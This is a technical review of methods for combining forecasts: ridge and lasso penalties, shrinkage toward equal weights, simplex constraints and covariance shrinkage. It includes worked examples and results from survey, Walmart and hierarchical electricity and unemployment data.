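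In large samples, estimating the weights adds about V/T to the expected squared error for each contrast, regardless of d. If the optimal weights lie a distance g from equality along a contrast, ignoring that distance adds g²d/T. Applying the best-mixture formula, s = v/(v + b), to each contrast separately gives a best share of V/(V + g²d), which is the ridge formula with λ = V/g². A single λ is therefore right for every contrast if the optimal weights depart from equality by similar distances in all of them.

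That condition can fail when one of two similar forecasts is consistently less noisy, because their optimal weights may then be far apart, while ridge pulls them together. The loss of accuracy is limited because the two forecasts are so alike. But if the optimal weights typically differ most between the most similar forecasts, moving all the weights toward equality by the same proportion is the better choice.

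### The penalty as a prior belief

Both kinds of shrinkage correspond to a prior, a probability distribution that describes the forecaster's beliefs about the weights before seeing the data. Suppose the combined errors are normal with variance V, and the forecaster's prior for each weight is normal with mean 1/K and variance τ². The most probable weights, given the past data, minimise

sum over t of (yₜ − w′fₜ)² / V + sum over i of (wᵢ − 1/K)² / τ²

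Multiplying by V turns this into the egalitarian ridge criterion with λ = V/τ². The prior is centred on the target, and its precision sets the strength of the pull. A forecaster who expects most optimal weights to lie within 0.4 of equal weighting might set τ to 0.2. With V = 0.50, that gives λ = 12.5. A common shock with variance 1 raises V to 1.50 and λ to 37.5, although the forecaster's opinion of the experts has not changed.

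Diebold and Peter Pauly took the Bayesian approach in 1990, in *The Use of Prior Information in Forecast Combination*. According to Diebold and Shin, the paper used Arnold Zellner's g-prior, which makes the prior covariance of the weights proportional to (F′F)⁻¹. This allows larger departures from the target where the forecasts hardly differ. The precision of the prior relative to the data is then the same in every direction, so the weights all move toward the prior weights by the same proportion.

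Their approach was empirical Bayes, in which the data also determine the strength of the prior. Su and colleagues tried this shrinkage on the Walmart sales and the US survey. It did worse than weights built from each expert's error variance and one common correlation, and they left its results out of their tables.

### A target built from past performance

Nothing in the Bayesian reading requires the prior to be centred on equality. If some experts have a better record, the target can favour them. Su and colleagues do this, but they also replace the usual measure of fit. Past errors enter their criterion only through the target, and the rest of it depends on how far each expert's current forecast lies from the others. Write pᵢ for the prior weights and dᵢ for the squared distance of expert i's current forecast from the simple average. The simplest version minimises

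sum over i of wᵢ²dᵢ + λ · (sum over i of (wᵢ − pᵢ)²)

with non-negative weights that sum to one. The solution is

wᵢ = (c + λpᵢ) / (λ + dᵢ)

where the constant c makes the weights sum to one. Three experts who forecast 2, 2.5 and 4.5 have squared distances of 1, 0.25 and 2.25. With equal prior weights and λ = 1, their weights are 0.31, 0.50 and 0.19. If a strong record gives the third expert a prior weight of 0.6 and leaves 0.2 for each of the others, the weights become 0.27, 0.44 and 0.29. The unusual forecast still loses more than half of its prior weight.

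The first term is a rough estimate of the combination's variance. It assumes that the current forecasts are independent draws around the right mean, and estimates each expert's variance from a single deviation. An expert whose forecast differs because of private information would therefore appear noisy. Su and colleagues acknowledge this, and use the track record in the penalty partly to protect such experts. They also prove that, with suitable λ, the excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of experts. The simple average has the same rate, so the theorem rules out a serious loss in large groups but does not guarantee a gain.

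Su and colleagues compare the squared penalty with an entropy penalty, the sum of pᵢ log(1/wᵢ). Apart from a constant, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The squared penalty corresponds to a normal prior and the entropy penalty to a Dirichlet prior, a distribution over positive weights that sum to one. They recommend the squared penalty when the prior weights are noisy and the entropy penalty when they are reliable, because the entropy penalty makes the final weights more sensitive to the prior weights.

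This advice is based on plots of the best weights for two experts, not on a comparison of forecast errors. Part of the difference between the entropy and squared penalties is also due to their strength. Close to the target, the entropy penalty is approximately the sum of (wᵢ − pᵢ)²/(2pᵢ), so it matches the squared penalty for an expert with a prior weight of 0.5 and is five times as strong for one with a prior weight of 0.1. A smaller λ would offset some of that, but the entropy penalty would still hold experts with small prior weights more tightly to those weights.

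For the accuracy trials, they averaged the forecasts from six versions of the method, which combined each of the two penalties with each of three transformations of the variance term. They took the prior weights from the error variances and common correlation, and chose λ by testing candidate values on past periods. The Walmart trial used 154 series, from total sales down to departments within stores. They used days 1 to 21 of the teams' forecasts as history and days 22 to 28 as the test. The errors below are relative to those of a naive forecast that repeats the previous day's sales.

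| Teams combined | Simple average | Prior weights alone | Prior weights and current forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.348 | 0.351 | 0.340 |
| 10 | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0.337 |
| 15 | 0.351 | 0.343 | 0.335 |
| 20 | 0.354 | 0.345 | 0.339 |
| 50 | 0.368 | 0.352 | 0.345 |

The regularised method beat the simple average by 2.26% to 6.22%. With 50 teams, the prior weights alone achieved two thirds of the gain, but with five teams they were slightly worse than equal weights. The test covers a single week, and the series overlap because department sales add up to store sales. Su and colleagues also picked the teams from the contest's final ranking, which nobody could have known in advance, though every method combined the same teams.

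Their second trial used the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 2000 to mid-2025, with forecasts for the current and the next quarter. Forecasters join and leave the survey, so their records are short and patchy. The prior weights alone did slightly worse than the simple average for all three variables. The full method improved on the simple average by 4.08% for growth in nominal GDP, 5.73% for the change in unemployment and 2.53% for consumer price inflation. Limiting the influence of extreme forecasts, by trimming them or pulling them in, gained less than 1%, so the track records seem to have helped even though they were a poor guide on their own. The inflation gain came almost entirely from the current quarter. For the next quarter the errors were nearly equal, at 1.194 and 1.197. The test period includes the pandemic quarters of 2020, whose large errors may dominate these results.

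### Weights shared across series

When a survey covers several variables, the target for one of them can come from the others. The European survey collects forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment at several horizons, and a person who is good at predicting one may be good at predicting another. Thompson, Qian and Vasnev (2022), in *Flexible global forecast combinations*, fit separate weights for each forecasting task but penalise their distance from a shared set of weights. With m tasks, the squared version minimises

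sum over k of [ wₖ′Σₖwₖ + λ‖wₖ‖² + γ‖wₖ − w̄‖² ]

where wₖ and Σₖ are the weights and error covariance matrix for task k, and ‖·‖² means the sum of squared entries. The method estimates the shared weights w̄ along with the rest, and at the solution they equal the average of the m sets. Setting γ to zero keeps the tasks separate, while a very large γ forces all of them to use the same weights.

The earlier example has two forecasters and D = 10. This calculation uses the same D for growth and inflation, omits the λ term, and replaces Σₖ with sums of squares. If the first forecaster's unpenalised weight is 0.9 for growth and 0.5 for inflation, setting γ = 5 changes these weights to 0.8 and 0.6, and both approach 0.7 as γ grows. If the unpenalised weight were 0.9 in both tasks, the penalty would not change it. Sharing can therefore preserve a real difference in skill between forecasters that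 shrinkage toward 1/K would reduce.

A volatile series has large errors, so it can dominate the summed loss and pull the shared weights toward the values that fit it best. Thompson and colleagues correct for this by dividing each task's loss by the lowest value the task could reach alone. They also allow sharing within groups of related tasks only.

In tests on simulated data and the European survey, intermediate sharing of weights typically gave the lowest out-of-sample error, and neither separate nor fully shared weights were best throughout. The forecaster must choose γ from the same short history used to estimate the weights.

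### Zero against equality in hierarchical series

Zero is a reasonable target when forecasts are combined to make a hierarchy of series add up. A country's electricity generation, for example, is the sum of generation from coal, gas, wind and other sources, but if an analyst forecasts each series separately, the forecasts of the parts rarely add up to the forecast of the total. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats reconciling these forecasts as forecast combination. Rooftop solar has a direct forecast and an indirect one, which is the forecast for all solar minus the forecast for large solar plants. Each series at the bottom of the hierarchy has one direct forecast and as many independent indirect ones as there are totals and subtotals. The weights on these candidates sum to one, and adding up the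 combined forecasts gives consistent totals. Li and colleagues prove that the optimal weights reproduce minimum-trace reconciliation, a widely used way to make such forecasts consistent.

A penalty can pull the weights on the indirect forecasts toward zero or toward equality. Because the weights sum to one, shrinking the indirect weights all the way to zero leaves all the weight on the direct forecast. This limit is the "bottom-up" method, which forecasts the smallest series and adds them up. It does not use the forecasts of the totals, but it still produces a usable forecast. Shrinking all the way to equality gives every candidate the same weight.

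Li and colleagues used two Australian datasets. The first covers 366 days of electricity generation in 23 series, 15 of them at the bottom level, with forecasts up to 7 days ahead from 67 starting dates. The second covers 163 months of unemployment in 63 series, 48 of them at the bottom level, with forecasts up to 12 months ahead from 21 starting dates. They chose λ on held-out data. The table gives RMSE averaged over all series and horizons. The estimated weights were calculated using the ordinary sample covariance matrix.

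| Method | Electricity | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts, which do not add up | 11.58 | 24.84 |
| Bottom-up, the limit of shrinkage to zero | 12.12 | 31.56 |
| Estimated weights, no penalty | 11.16 | 24.14 |
| Egalitarian ridge, all series fitted jointly | 11.12 | 23.51 |
| Egalitarian ridge, each series fitted separately | 11.08 | 23.13 |

The bottom-up method is clearly the worst in both columns, which is evidence against heavy shrinkage to zero. The comparison is uneven, though, because one penalty is at its extreme while the other is tuned. A moderate pull toward the direct forecasts might have done much better than the bottom-up limit, but the main results don't include such a penalty.

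The gain from the egalitarian penalty depends on how noisy the covariance estimate is. It is 0.7% for electricity and 4.2% for the larger unemployment dataset, and part of it comes from fitting each series separately, which ignores noisy covariances between series. When Li and colleagues first stabilised the covariance matrix by blending it with a simpler one, the errors without a penalty were 11.08 for electricity and 22.60 for unemployment, and egalitarian ridge lowered them only to 11.06 and 22.42. For total unemployment, the most aggregated series, the original forecast had an RMSE of 115.57, and every method that made the forecasts consistent did worse, with or without a penalty.

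## Penalties that drop forecasts from the combination

A lasso penalty can remove forecasts from the combination altogether, whereas ridge penalties keep every forecast, however poor its record. With 23 forecasters, the simple average gives the worst the same 4% weight as the best, and egalitarian ridge pulls all the weights toward that figure.

### How the lasso sets a weight to zero

The lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, penalises absolute weights instead of squared ones. The forecaster minimises

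sum over t of (yₜ − w′fₜ)² + λ · (sum over i of |wᵢ|)

Under ridge, cutting a weight from 0.02 to 0.01 saves almost nothing, because the square of a small number is tiny. The weights therefore approach zero without reaching it. Under the lasso, each unit of weight costs λ, however small the weight already is. A forecast gets a non-zero weight only if the first sliver of it would reduce the squared error at a rate above λ. Let rₜ be the error that remains in period t when forecast i has no weight and the others have their best penalised weights. The weight on forecast i stays at zero as long as

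2 · |sum over t of fᵢₜrₜ| ≤ λ

The two forecasts in the first ridge example have unpenalised weights of 0.9 and 0.1. While both weights are positive, the lasso lowers each by λ/320, so at λ = 32 the smaller weight reaches zero and the larger one has fallen to 0.8.

That is a poor result for a forecast combination. Dropping forecast 2 may be sensible, but the lasso then gives forecast 1 a weight of 0.8 when it should be 1. If both forecasts are 2, the combined forecast is 1.6. The penalty also doesn't even out the two weights, since the gap between them stays at 0.8 throughout. Diebold and Shin write that lasso methods select in the right direction but "shrink in the wrong direction".

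### Correlated forecasts and the elastic net

The lasso's selection is unstable when forecasts are similar. If two forecasts are identical, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) fit the past equally well and have the same sum of absolute values. If they are nearly identical, small chance variations in the sample determine which one the lasso keeps. In *Linear Hybrid Shrinkage of Weights for Forecast Selection and Combination*, Schulz, Setzer and Balla (2022) warn that the lasso tends to keep one forecast from a correlated group, and that it can overfit when several accurate forecasts share a short record. Survey forecasts usually fit this description, and selection is even less reliable when common factors drive all of them.

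*Hierarchical forecasting* (2026) combined forecasts across a hierarchy of series by regression and found that ridge improved accuracy more than lasso did. It attributes the difference to each forecast containing some information useful for the other series, which is lost when a forecast is dropped.

Hui Zou and Trevor Hastie's elastic net, from 2005, mixes the lasso and ridge penalties:

λ · sum over i of [α|wᵢ| + (1 − α)wᵢ²]

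The elastic net becomes the lasso when α is 1 and ridge when α is 0. For two identical forecasts, the squared part of the penalty is 1 when one forecast has all the weight and ½ when they share it equally, so the elastic net favours sharing. The table applies each penalty to the same pair of forecasts at λ = 32. The last column gives the combined forecast when both forecasters predict 2.

| Penalty | Weight on forecast 1 | Weight on forecast 2 | Combined forecast |
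|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| Lasso | 0.80 | 0 | 1.60 |
| Elastic net, α = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 1.64 |
| Ridge | 0.47 | 0.36 | 1.67 |

The elastic net keeps both forecasts and brings their weights closer together. It can still drop a forecast, but only under a stronger penalty. It also shares the lasso's main fault, since every penalised combination in the table is well below 2.

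Evidence for the elastic net in forecast combination is limited. Feng and colleagues found it the best of their shrinkage methods for combining forecasts of US share returns, at two sample splits. But they measured this on the validation data they had used to choose λ, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform on new data.

### Selecting first, then shrinking toward equality

The egalitarian lasso shrinks the weights toward 1/K instead of zero by penalising the sum of |wᵢ − 1/K|. As with egalitarian ridge, a forecaster can fit it with ordinary lasso software by regressing the simple average's past errors on the individual forecasts. In the earlier two-forecast example with D = 10 and weights that sum to one, the egalitarian lasso lowers the unpenalised weight of 0.9 by λ/10 until it reaches 0.5. The weight is 0.7 at λ = 2 and exactly 0.5 at any λ of 4 or more.

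The egalitarian lasso can set weights to exactly 1/K rather than exactly zero. A weight of zero would occur only by coincidence, so in practice this penalty drops no forecasts. The same is true of an egalitarian elastic net. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), which used an AI agent to search for combination methods, describes a run that ended with a blend of an egalitarian elastic net and a lasso that does drop forecasters.

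Diebold and Shin wanted a method that drops some forecasts and equalises the rest. Their partially egalitarian lasso has two penalties:

λ₁ · sum over i of |wᵢ| + λ₂ · sum over i of |wᵢ − 1/p(w)|

where p(w) is the number of non-zero weights. This is hard to minimise because the target jumps whenever a forecast drops out. With four forecasts in use the target is 1/4, and if one weight slips from 0.001 to zero, the target for the other three becomes 1/3.

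They therefore split the problem into two steps:

1. Run an ordinary lasso on all K forecasts and note which k of them have non-zero weights. This works even when there are more forecasts than periods.
2. Discard the lasso's weights and start again with the k survivors. Either average them, or estimate new weights and shrink those toward 1/k with egalitarian ridge or the egalitarian lasso.

Step 2 takes only the list of selected forecasts from step 1, so the lasso's shrinkage of the weights toward zero no longer lowers the combined forecast. In the two-forecast example, step 1 drops forecast 2 and step 2 restores forecast 1 to a weight of 1.

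### Why non-negative weights already act as a lasso

There is an older way to get zero weights, which needs no λ. The simplex constraint requires the weights to be non-negative and to sum to one. If N is the total size of any negative weights, then for every set of weights that sums to one

sum over i of |wᵢ| = 1 + 2N

When the weights must sum to one, a lasso penalty penalises only negative weights. Once λ is large enough to eliminate them, the result is the simplex solution, and increasing λ further changes nothing. If the forecaster imposes the simplex constraint from the start, no weight can be negative, so the lasso penalty always equals λ and has no effect on the best weights.

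The good and poor forecasts from the earlier table, with error variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.8, have optimal weights of 1.33 and −0.33. The simplex constraint changes the weights to 1 and 0, which raises the error variance from 0.80 to 1.00, still less than half of the simple average's 2.05.

The constraint can also be read as an adjustment to Σ. Zou and colleagues cite Jagannathan and Ma (2003), who showed that simplex weights equal the unconstrained optimal weights for an altered covariance matrix. In this example, the altered matrix has a covariance of 1.0 instead of 1.6, and the poor forecast's variance is 2.8 instead of 4. With those numbers, the standard formula gives weights of exactly 1 and 0. Shrinking the covariance helps when its large value is an accident of a short sample, but loses accuracy when the large value is real, as it is here.

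Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone (2015), in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, applied the simplex constraint to GDP and inflation forecasts from the European survey. They found that, with the constraint, estimating the weights remained viable even with many forecasters. Diebold and Shin note that this estimator is a special case of the lasso. Averkamp (2024), in *Forecast Combination with Constrained Weights*, develops a wider family of lasso methods whose weights sum to one, including versions that shrink toward prior weights.

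### What the weight constraints guarantee

Zou and colleagues compare five sets of permitted weights: any weights, weights that sum to one, weights that each lie between zero and one, nonnegative weights that sum to one (the simplex), and weights whose squares sum to one. For regression weights, they prove that the solution is unique under the first four sets whenever the smallest eigenvalue of F′F is positive, meaning that no forecast is an exact linear combination of the others over the sample.

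That condition always fails when there are more forecasters than periods, as with 23 forecasters and 20 quarters. A ridge penalty fixes this, but the simplex constraint alone does not. If two forecasters made identical forecasts throughout the window, any split of their joint weight would satisfy the constraint and fit equally well. Weights whose squares sum to one need a separate condition, because the set of such weights is curved and the usual convexity argument does not apply.

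The constraints compared here differ in sparsity, meaning how many weights are exactly zero. The probability of an exact zero is zero when the weights are free, only have to sum to one, or have squares that sum to one. The other two constraints can produce zeros when the unconstrained solution lies outside the permitted set and the best permitted point is on its edge. Weights computed from each forecaster's own record, such as inverse error variances, also lie on the simplex (they are non-negative and sum to one), but they are practically never zero, because the constraint produces zeros only when all the weights are fitted jointly.

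On the simplex, the rule for optimal weights extends to dropped forecasts. The errors of the retained forecasts all have the same covariance with the combined error, and the errors of the dropped forecasts have a covariance with it that is at least as high. In the example, only the good forecast is retained, so the combined error is that forecast's error, which has a variance of 1. The poor forecast's error has a covariance of 1.6 with it. A fairly accurate forecast can therefore be dropped because its errors are too similar to those of the others.

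Zou and colleagues also bound the expected squared error. The bound is infinite if the weights are unrestricted or only have to sum to one, and finite if each weight must lie between zero and one. It is lower still on the simplex, where the weights must also sum to one, because two of its terms lack a factor of K. These bounds describe worst cases, and restricting the weights to the simplex to guard against them introduces bias whenever the best weights lie outside it.

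Regularising simplex weights further requires a different penalty. Roccazzella, Gambetti and Vrins (2022), in *Optimal and robust combination of forecasts via constrained optimization and shrinkage*, penalise divergence from a reference set of weights and keep the weights non-negative. Their method selects and weights the forecasts in one step.

### The European survey, with the penalty chosen in hindsight

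In their test on euro-area GDP growth from 2000Q4 to 2016Q4, Diebold and Shin used the 23 forecasters who had answered the survey most often and filled gaps in the records with a statistical filter. Their estimation window grew from five quarters to a maximum of 20.

The table gives the RMSE in percentage points at the λ that turned out best over the evaluation period.

| Method | RMSE | Average number of forecasters kept |
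|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.50 | 23 |
| Ridge | 1.51 | 23 |
| Lasso | 1.52 | 2.7 |
| Egalitarian ridge | 1.50 | 23 |
| Egalitarian lasso | 1.50 | 23 |
| Partially egalitarian lasso | 1.40 | 3.0 |

Both egalitarian penalties worked best when they were so strong that they reproduced the simple average. The partially egalitarian lasso had the same error in all three versions of step 2, because the best second penalty was again so strong that it effectively averaged the remaining forecasters. In effect, the best procedure was to discard about 20 of the 23 forecasters and average the rest.

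Hindsight can't fully explain the gain, since ridge and the plain lasso had the same advantage and did not beat the simple average. Dropping forecasters was not enough either, since the plain lasso also kept only about three. Most of the difference between 1.52 and 1.40 probably comes from giving the remaining forecasters equal weights that sum to one, although the two methods used different values of λ and did not always keep the same forecasters.

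The selected group included forecasters with poor records. Ranked by accuracy over the whole period, the best forecaster was selected in 27 of 65 quarters, the second-worst in 25 and the second-best in none. A lasso tends to select forecasters who add information to what the others provide, and that can include someone who is often wrong but makes different errors from the rest. Forecasters were selected for long stretches at a time, and the worst appeared mostly toward the end of the sample, after the 2008–09 recession. Diebold and Shin suggest that some people may forecast better in recessions and others in recoveries. If so, the best weights change over time, which is the third kind of volatility.

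The result held up in two variations. In the quarters with a full 20-quarter window, the simple average had an RMSE of 1.64 and the partially egalitarian lasso had 1.50 or 1.51. The second variation used an adaptive lasso in step 1, which runs ridge first and then penalises each forecaster in proportion to 1/|ridge weight|^(1/3), so that small weights go to zero sooner. The RMSE fell to 1.33, with an average of only 1.7 forecasters kept. The p-value against the simple average was 0.17, slightly weaker evidence than the 0.15 for the ordinary version, because relying on one or two people made the gain more erratic as well as larger.

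### Rules that need no penalty strength

Nobody could have known the best λ in 2000, so Diebold and Shin stopped estimating penalties and instead copied the form of the solution, with rules that pick a few forecasters and average them. One rule ranks individuals by their squared errors over the past 20 quarters and averages the top few. Another uses the lasso to rank them. A third, which they call the best average, computes the past error of every possible average of up to six forecasters and uses the one with the lowest error. With 23 forecasters, that means comparing 145,498 averages each quarter.

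*On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* (2020) connects this search to penalised estimation. It considers every subset of forecasters up to some size and, within each, uses a ridge penalty to shrink simplex weights toward equality. As the penalty parameter λ grows without limit, the weights within each subset become equal, and only the choice of subset remains. Elliott (2011) had already proposed averaging the forecasts in the best subset.

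| Rule | RMSE | p-value against simple average |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 3 best individuals | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Average of up to 6 best individuals | 1.44 | 0.29 |
| Average of up to 6 chosen by lasso | 1.47 | 0.29 |
| Best average of up to 6 | 1.44 | 0.27 |
| Best average of up to 6, last 2 quarters only | 1.36 | 0.07 |
| Best average of up to 6, window also chosen | 1.38 | 0.11 |

The rules with a fixed group of three forecasters and a fixed window of two quarters still involve hindsight, because those numbers were chosen by comparing results. In the other rows, the rule sets the number of forecasters each quarter from past performance, and in the last row it also sets the window, up to 40 quarters. Moving from hindsight to a usable rule with a 20-quarter window raises the RMSE from 1.40 to 1.44, which loses about 40% of the gain. Ranking forecasters by lasso did slightly worse than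 ranking them one at a time, which is surprising if the lasso's advantage is finding forecasters who complement one another.

Choosing the window seems to more than recover the lost accuracy. On average, this rule used 1.4 forecasters and a window of two quarters, so it mostly relied on whichever forecaster had recently been most accurate.

However, the combination may have used outcomes that were not yet known when the forecasts were made. The forecast for 2000Q4 came from the survey of 2000Q2, when the latest growth figure was for 1999Q4. Diebold and Shin write that they estimated the first weights from the forecasts for 1999Q3 to 2000Q3. If so, three of those five outcomes were not yet available, and a two-quarter window ending at the same point would contain only unavailable outcomes. This could improve the results considerably, because year-on-year growth rates in neighbouring quarters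 overlap by three quarters, so a forecaster who was right about one is likely to be right about the next. The errors were lowest for windows of two and three quarters. The 1.44 is more trustworthy than the 1.38, since only three of the 20 quarters in its window would be affected. But all the errors, including the 1.44, were calculated from growth data as revised by 2018, which no one had at the time.

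None of these gains is significant at the 5% level. The lowest p-value among around 50 variants is 0.07, which would be unremarkable even if none were truly better than the simple average. But the test can hardly settle whether a trimming rule works, because it can't distinguish even the best of the 23 forecasters, identified with full hindsight, from their average (p = 0.27).

The test statistic grows with the square root of the number of forecasts. If the gain and its variability stayed the same, the partially egalitarian lasso would need about 157 quarters, or 39 years, to reach one-sided significance at the 5% level. The best average of up to six would need about 470 quarters. One survey of one variable will not provide that much data, so the case for dropping forecasters needs similar results from other data.

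### Later methods that select and shrink

Lasso either keeps a forecast or drops it entirely, and with a short record it can drop the wrong ones. Schulz and colleagues proposed linear hybrid shrinkage, which reduces the weights of lower-ranked forecasts gradually. The method ranks the forecasts by past squared error and selects the top k. It then moves the estimated weights of those k a share s of the way toward 1/k, and the other weights the same share of the way toward zero. Suppose three forecasts have estimated weights of 0.90, −0.10 and 0.20, and the first two rank highest. With k = 2 and s = 0.5, the weights become 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The third forecast drops out only at s = 1. Both k and s are chosen by cross-validation.

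They tested the method on simulated errors in 500 scenarios, with 8 to 16 forecasts, 30 to 70 past periods and correlations from 0.4 to 0.9. The least accurate forecast had an error variance two to five times that of the most accurate. The table gives the mean squared error over all scenarios and the number of scenarios in which each method did best.

| Method | Mean squared error | Scenarios won |
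|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.317 | 2 |
| Partially egalitarian lasso, survivors averaged | 1.231 | 0 |
| Estimated weights | 0.772 | 45 |
| Partially egalitarian lasso, survivors shrunk by ridge | 0.733 | 80 |
| Uniform shrinkage toward 1/K | 0.727 | 51 |
| Egalitarian lasso | 0.725 | 118 |
| Linear hybrid shrinkage | 0.714 | 179 |

A version that ranked forecasts by their importance to the combination, instead of by their own errors, had a mean squared error of 0.729 and performed best in the remaining 25 scenarios.

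Linear hybrid shrinkage reduced the error by 1.5% compared with the egalitarian lasso and by 7.5% compared with unpenalised weights. Its 46% gain over the simple average is much less informative, because even unpenalised weights easily beat the simple average in these simulations. This is the opposite of the forecast combination puzzle, and it happened because the forecasters differed greatly in skill and Σ never changed. For the same reasons, averaging the forecasts the lasso kept was nearly the worst approach in the simulations, although it was the best in the European survey.

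The correlation between errors largely determined whether selection helped. With 16 forecasts and a correlation of 0.4, linear hybrid shrinkage had a mean squared error of 0.664, against 0.689 for the partially egalitarian lasso with ridge and 0.706 for the egalitarian lasso. At a correlation of 0.9 the egalitarian lasso did better, with 0.430 against 0.475. At high correlations the best weights on poor forecasts are negative, so shrinking them to zero reduces accuracy. Real survey errors are often highly correlated, but few samples are long enough to estimate negative weights well. All the simulated errors were normal with constant variances, so the trial does not cover volatile series of the second or third kind.

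Schulz's *Non-Linear Hybrid Shrinkage* replaces the uniform shrinkage of an earlier method with a lasso. The new method first selects the forecasters, then uses the penalty to pull each weight toward either zero or equal weighting. In simulations, it outperformed the benchmarks when there were many forecasters.

Integer programming attacks the selection problem directly. Matsypura, Thompson and Vasnev (2017), in *Optimal Selection of Expert Forecasts with Integer Programming*, look for the subset whose simple average has the lowest error variance. Following the notation of Thompson and colleagues, let z be a vector with a 1 for each forecast in the subset and a 0 for the rest. The problem is to minimise

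z′Σz / (1′z)²

This quantity is the past mean squared error of the subset's average when Σ is estimated from past squared errors and cross-products. The method therefore solves the same problem as the best-average rule, but without the limit of six forecasters. With 23 forecasters there are about 8.4 million subsets, and an integer-programming solver can find the best one without checking them all. *No-Regret Forecasting with Egalitarian Committees* (2021) also uses integer optimisation to form groups of forecasters, with weights on the simplex. A better search does not remove the noise in Σ. The best record among millions of subsets is probably due partly to luck, and a more thorough search makes this problem worse.

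Liu, Hao and Wang (2024), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle Using Double Shrinkages*, combine both directions of shrinkage, using weighted least squares to pull the weights toward equality and a regularisation constraint to pull them toward zero. Their method was significantly more accurate than the simple average for excess returns on the S&P 500, and it was also more accurate for macroeconomic indicators. Pulling the weights toward zero does less harm to forecasts of returns than to forecasts of inflation, because the average monthly excess return is small compared with the month-to-month variation in returns.

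Liu and colleagues found that shrinking the weights toward equality had more effect in recessions, while shrinking them toward zero had more effect in expansions. This fits the theory of estimation error, which favours equal weights when errors are large. There are better grounds for dropping a forecast in calmer periods.

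## Penalties based on how forecast errors move together

Forecasters share most of their errors. For example, nearly all of them underpredict inflation when oil prices jump unexpectedly. Weights that sum to one can't remove this shared error. They can only exploit the differences between forecasters, which are small and hard to measure from a short record. Some methods therefore use information about how the errors move together to set how much the weights depend on those differences.

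### Why shared errors make Σ hard to invert

Suppose ten forecasts have errors with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between every pair. The eigenvalues of Σ give the error variance along different directions. The eigenvalue is 9.1 for the direction in which all ten errors move together, and 0.1 for each of the other nine directions, which are contrasts such as forecast 1 minus forecast 2. The optimal weights depend on Σ⁻¹, whose eigenvalues are the reciprocals, 0.11 and 10. A mistake in estimating a contrast therefore affects the weights far more than a mistake in estimating the common error.

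In a sample of 20 periods, some contrasts look much less variable than they are. The smallest sample eigenvalue would typically be about 0.015, with a reciprocal of about 67. The estimated weights rely heavily on that contrast because it seemed to cancel error over those 20 periods while adding almost none. Shi, Su and Xie (2025) note in *ℓ2-Relaxation* that the sample matrix is always singular when there are more forecasts than periods. Some set of weights would then have fitted every past outcome perfectly, and the formula no longer works.

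### Ridge as a change to Σ

For weights that sum to one, the criterion with a ridge penalty is w′Σw + λw′w. Thompson and colleagues rearrange it as

w′(Σ + λI)w

The penalised weights are therefore the optimal weights for a different matrix, with λ added to every error variance and the covariances left alone:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹1 / (1′(Σ + λI)⁻¹1)

Ridge has the same effect as adding independent noise with variance λ to each forecast. As λ grows, this noise outweighs the real differences between the forecasts and the weights approach 1/K. Here λ is on the scale of Σ, so a regression that sums squared errors over T periods needs a penalty T times as large for the same effect.

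In the ten-forecast example, λ = 0.1 raises the large eigenvalue only from 9.1 to 9.2. The misleading sample eigenvalue rises from 0.015 to 0.115, which cuts its reciprocal from 67 to about 9, close to the true value of 10.

Suppose two forecasts have error variances of 1 and 1.1 and a covariance of 0.95, so that the optimal weight on the first is 0.75. If the sample covariance is 1.00, the formula without a penalty gives the first forecast a weight of 1.00. With λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.63 at the true covariance and 0.67 at the sample covariance, so the same mistake moves the weight by 0.04 instead of 0.25. For this pair, the unpenalised mistake raises the error variance only from 0.988 to 1.000, but the losses become serious when many forecasts add many such contrasts.

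### Shrinking the covariance matrix

Statisticians who estimate large covariance matrices often stabilise them by blending in a simpler matrix:

(1 − a)Σ + a·m·I

where m is the average error variance and a is a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying a matrix by a constant doesn't change the weights, so this blend gives the same weights as a ridge penalty of λ = a·m/(1 − a). When m is 1, replacing a tenth of the matrix has the same effect as setting λ to 0.11.

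In a 2020 working paper, Roccazzella and colleagues use this equivalence to set the ridge penalty without cross-validation, which they describe as computationally demanding and potentially harmful. In the published version, they treat the forecasts like assets in a portfolio and give a formula for the best penalty toward equal weights. In a simulation and two economic applications, the working paper's combinations beat both the simple average and a trimmed average, and did at least as well as the best individual models.

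The penalty that gives the most accurate matrix may not give the best forecast, though. The best-known shrinkage rules, by Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf, choose a to make the entries of the matrix as accurate as possible. For the ten forecasts above and 40 past periods, the ideal value by that standard is only about 0.06, because a matrix without correlations poorly describes errors with a correlation of 0.9. But the ten forecasts are interchangeable, so equal weights are optimal and λ should be infinite. With a = 0.06, the weights move only about 40% of the way to equality.

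The sample covariance matrix can also be shrunk towards other targets. One of Ledoit and Wolf's targets gives every pair of errors the same correlation but keeps each forecaster's error variance, so even complete shrinkage generally gives more weight to the more accurate forecasters.

Thompson and colleagues give a practical reason to penalise the weights instead. Many shrinkage estimators can't handle missing data, which are common in surveys, but a ridge penalty works with any estimate of Σ, including one built from incomplete records. Li and colleagues do both for hierarchical series, shrinking the covariance matrix and penalising the weights.

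### Negative weights

Raising the diagonal of Σ also makes negative weights rarer. With two forecasts, the less accurate one has a negative optimal weight when the covariance of the errors exceeds the smaller error variance. The good and poor forecasts from the first table have error variances of 1 and 4. At a correlation of 0.8, their covariance is 1.6, so the poor forecast's weight is negative without a penalty. Any λ above 0.6 makes both weights positive.

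If the correlation is real, this discards information. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, allow negative weights but trim them at a threshold that the forecaster tunes like a penalty. The working-paper version reports that the method can beat equal weights on the European survey by over 20% for unemployment, by as much as 20% for GDP growth and by over 10% for inflation. The abstract presents these as gains the method "can deliver", so they are probably closer to the best cases than to the average.

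### Relaxing the conditions for optimal weights

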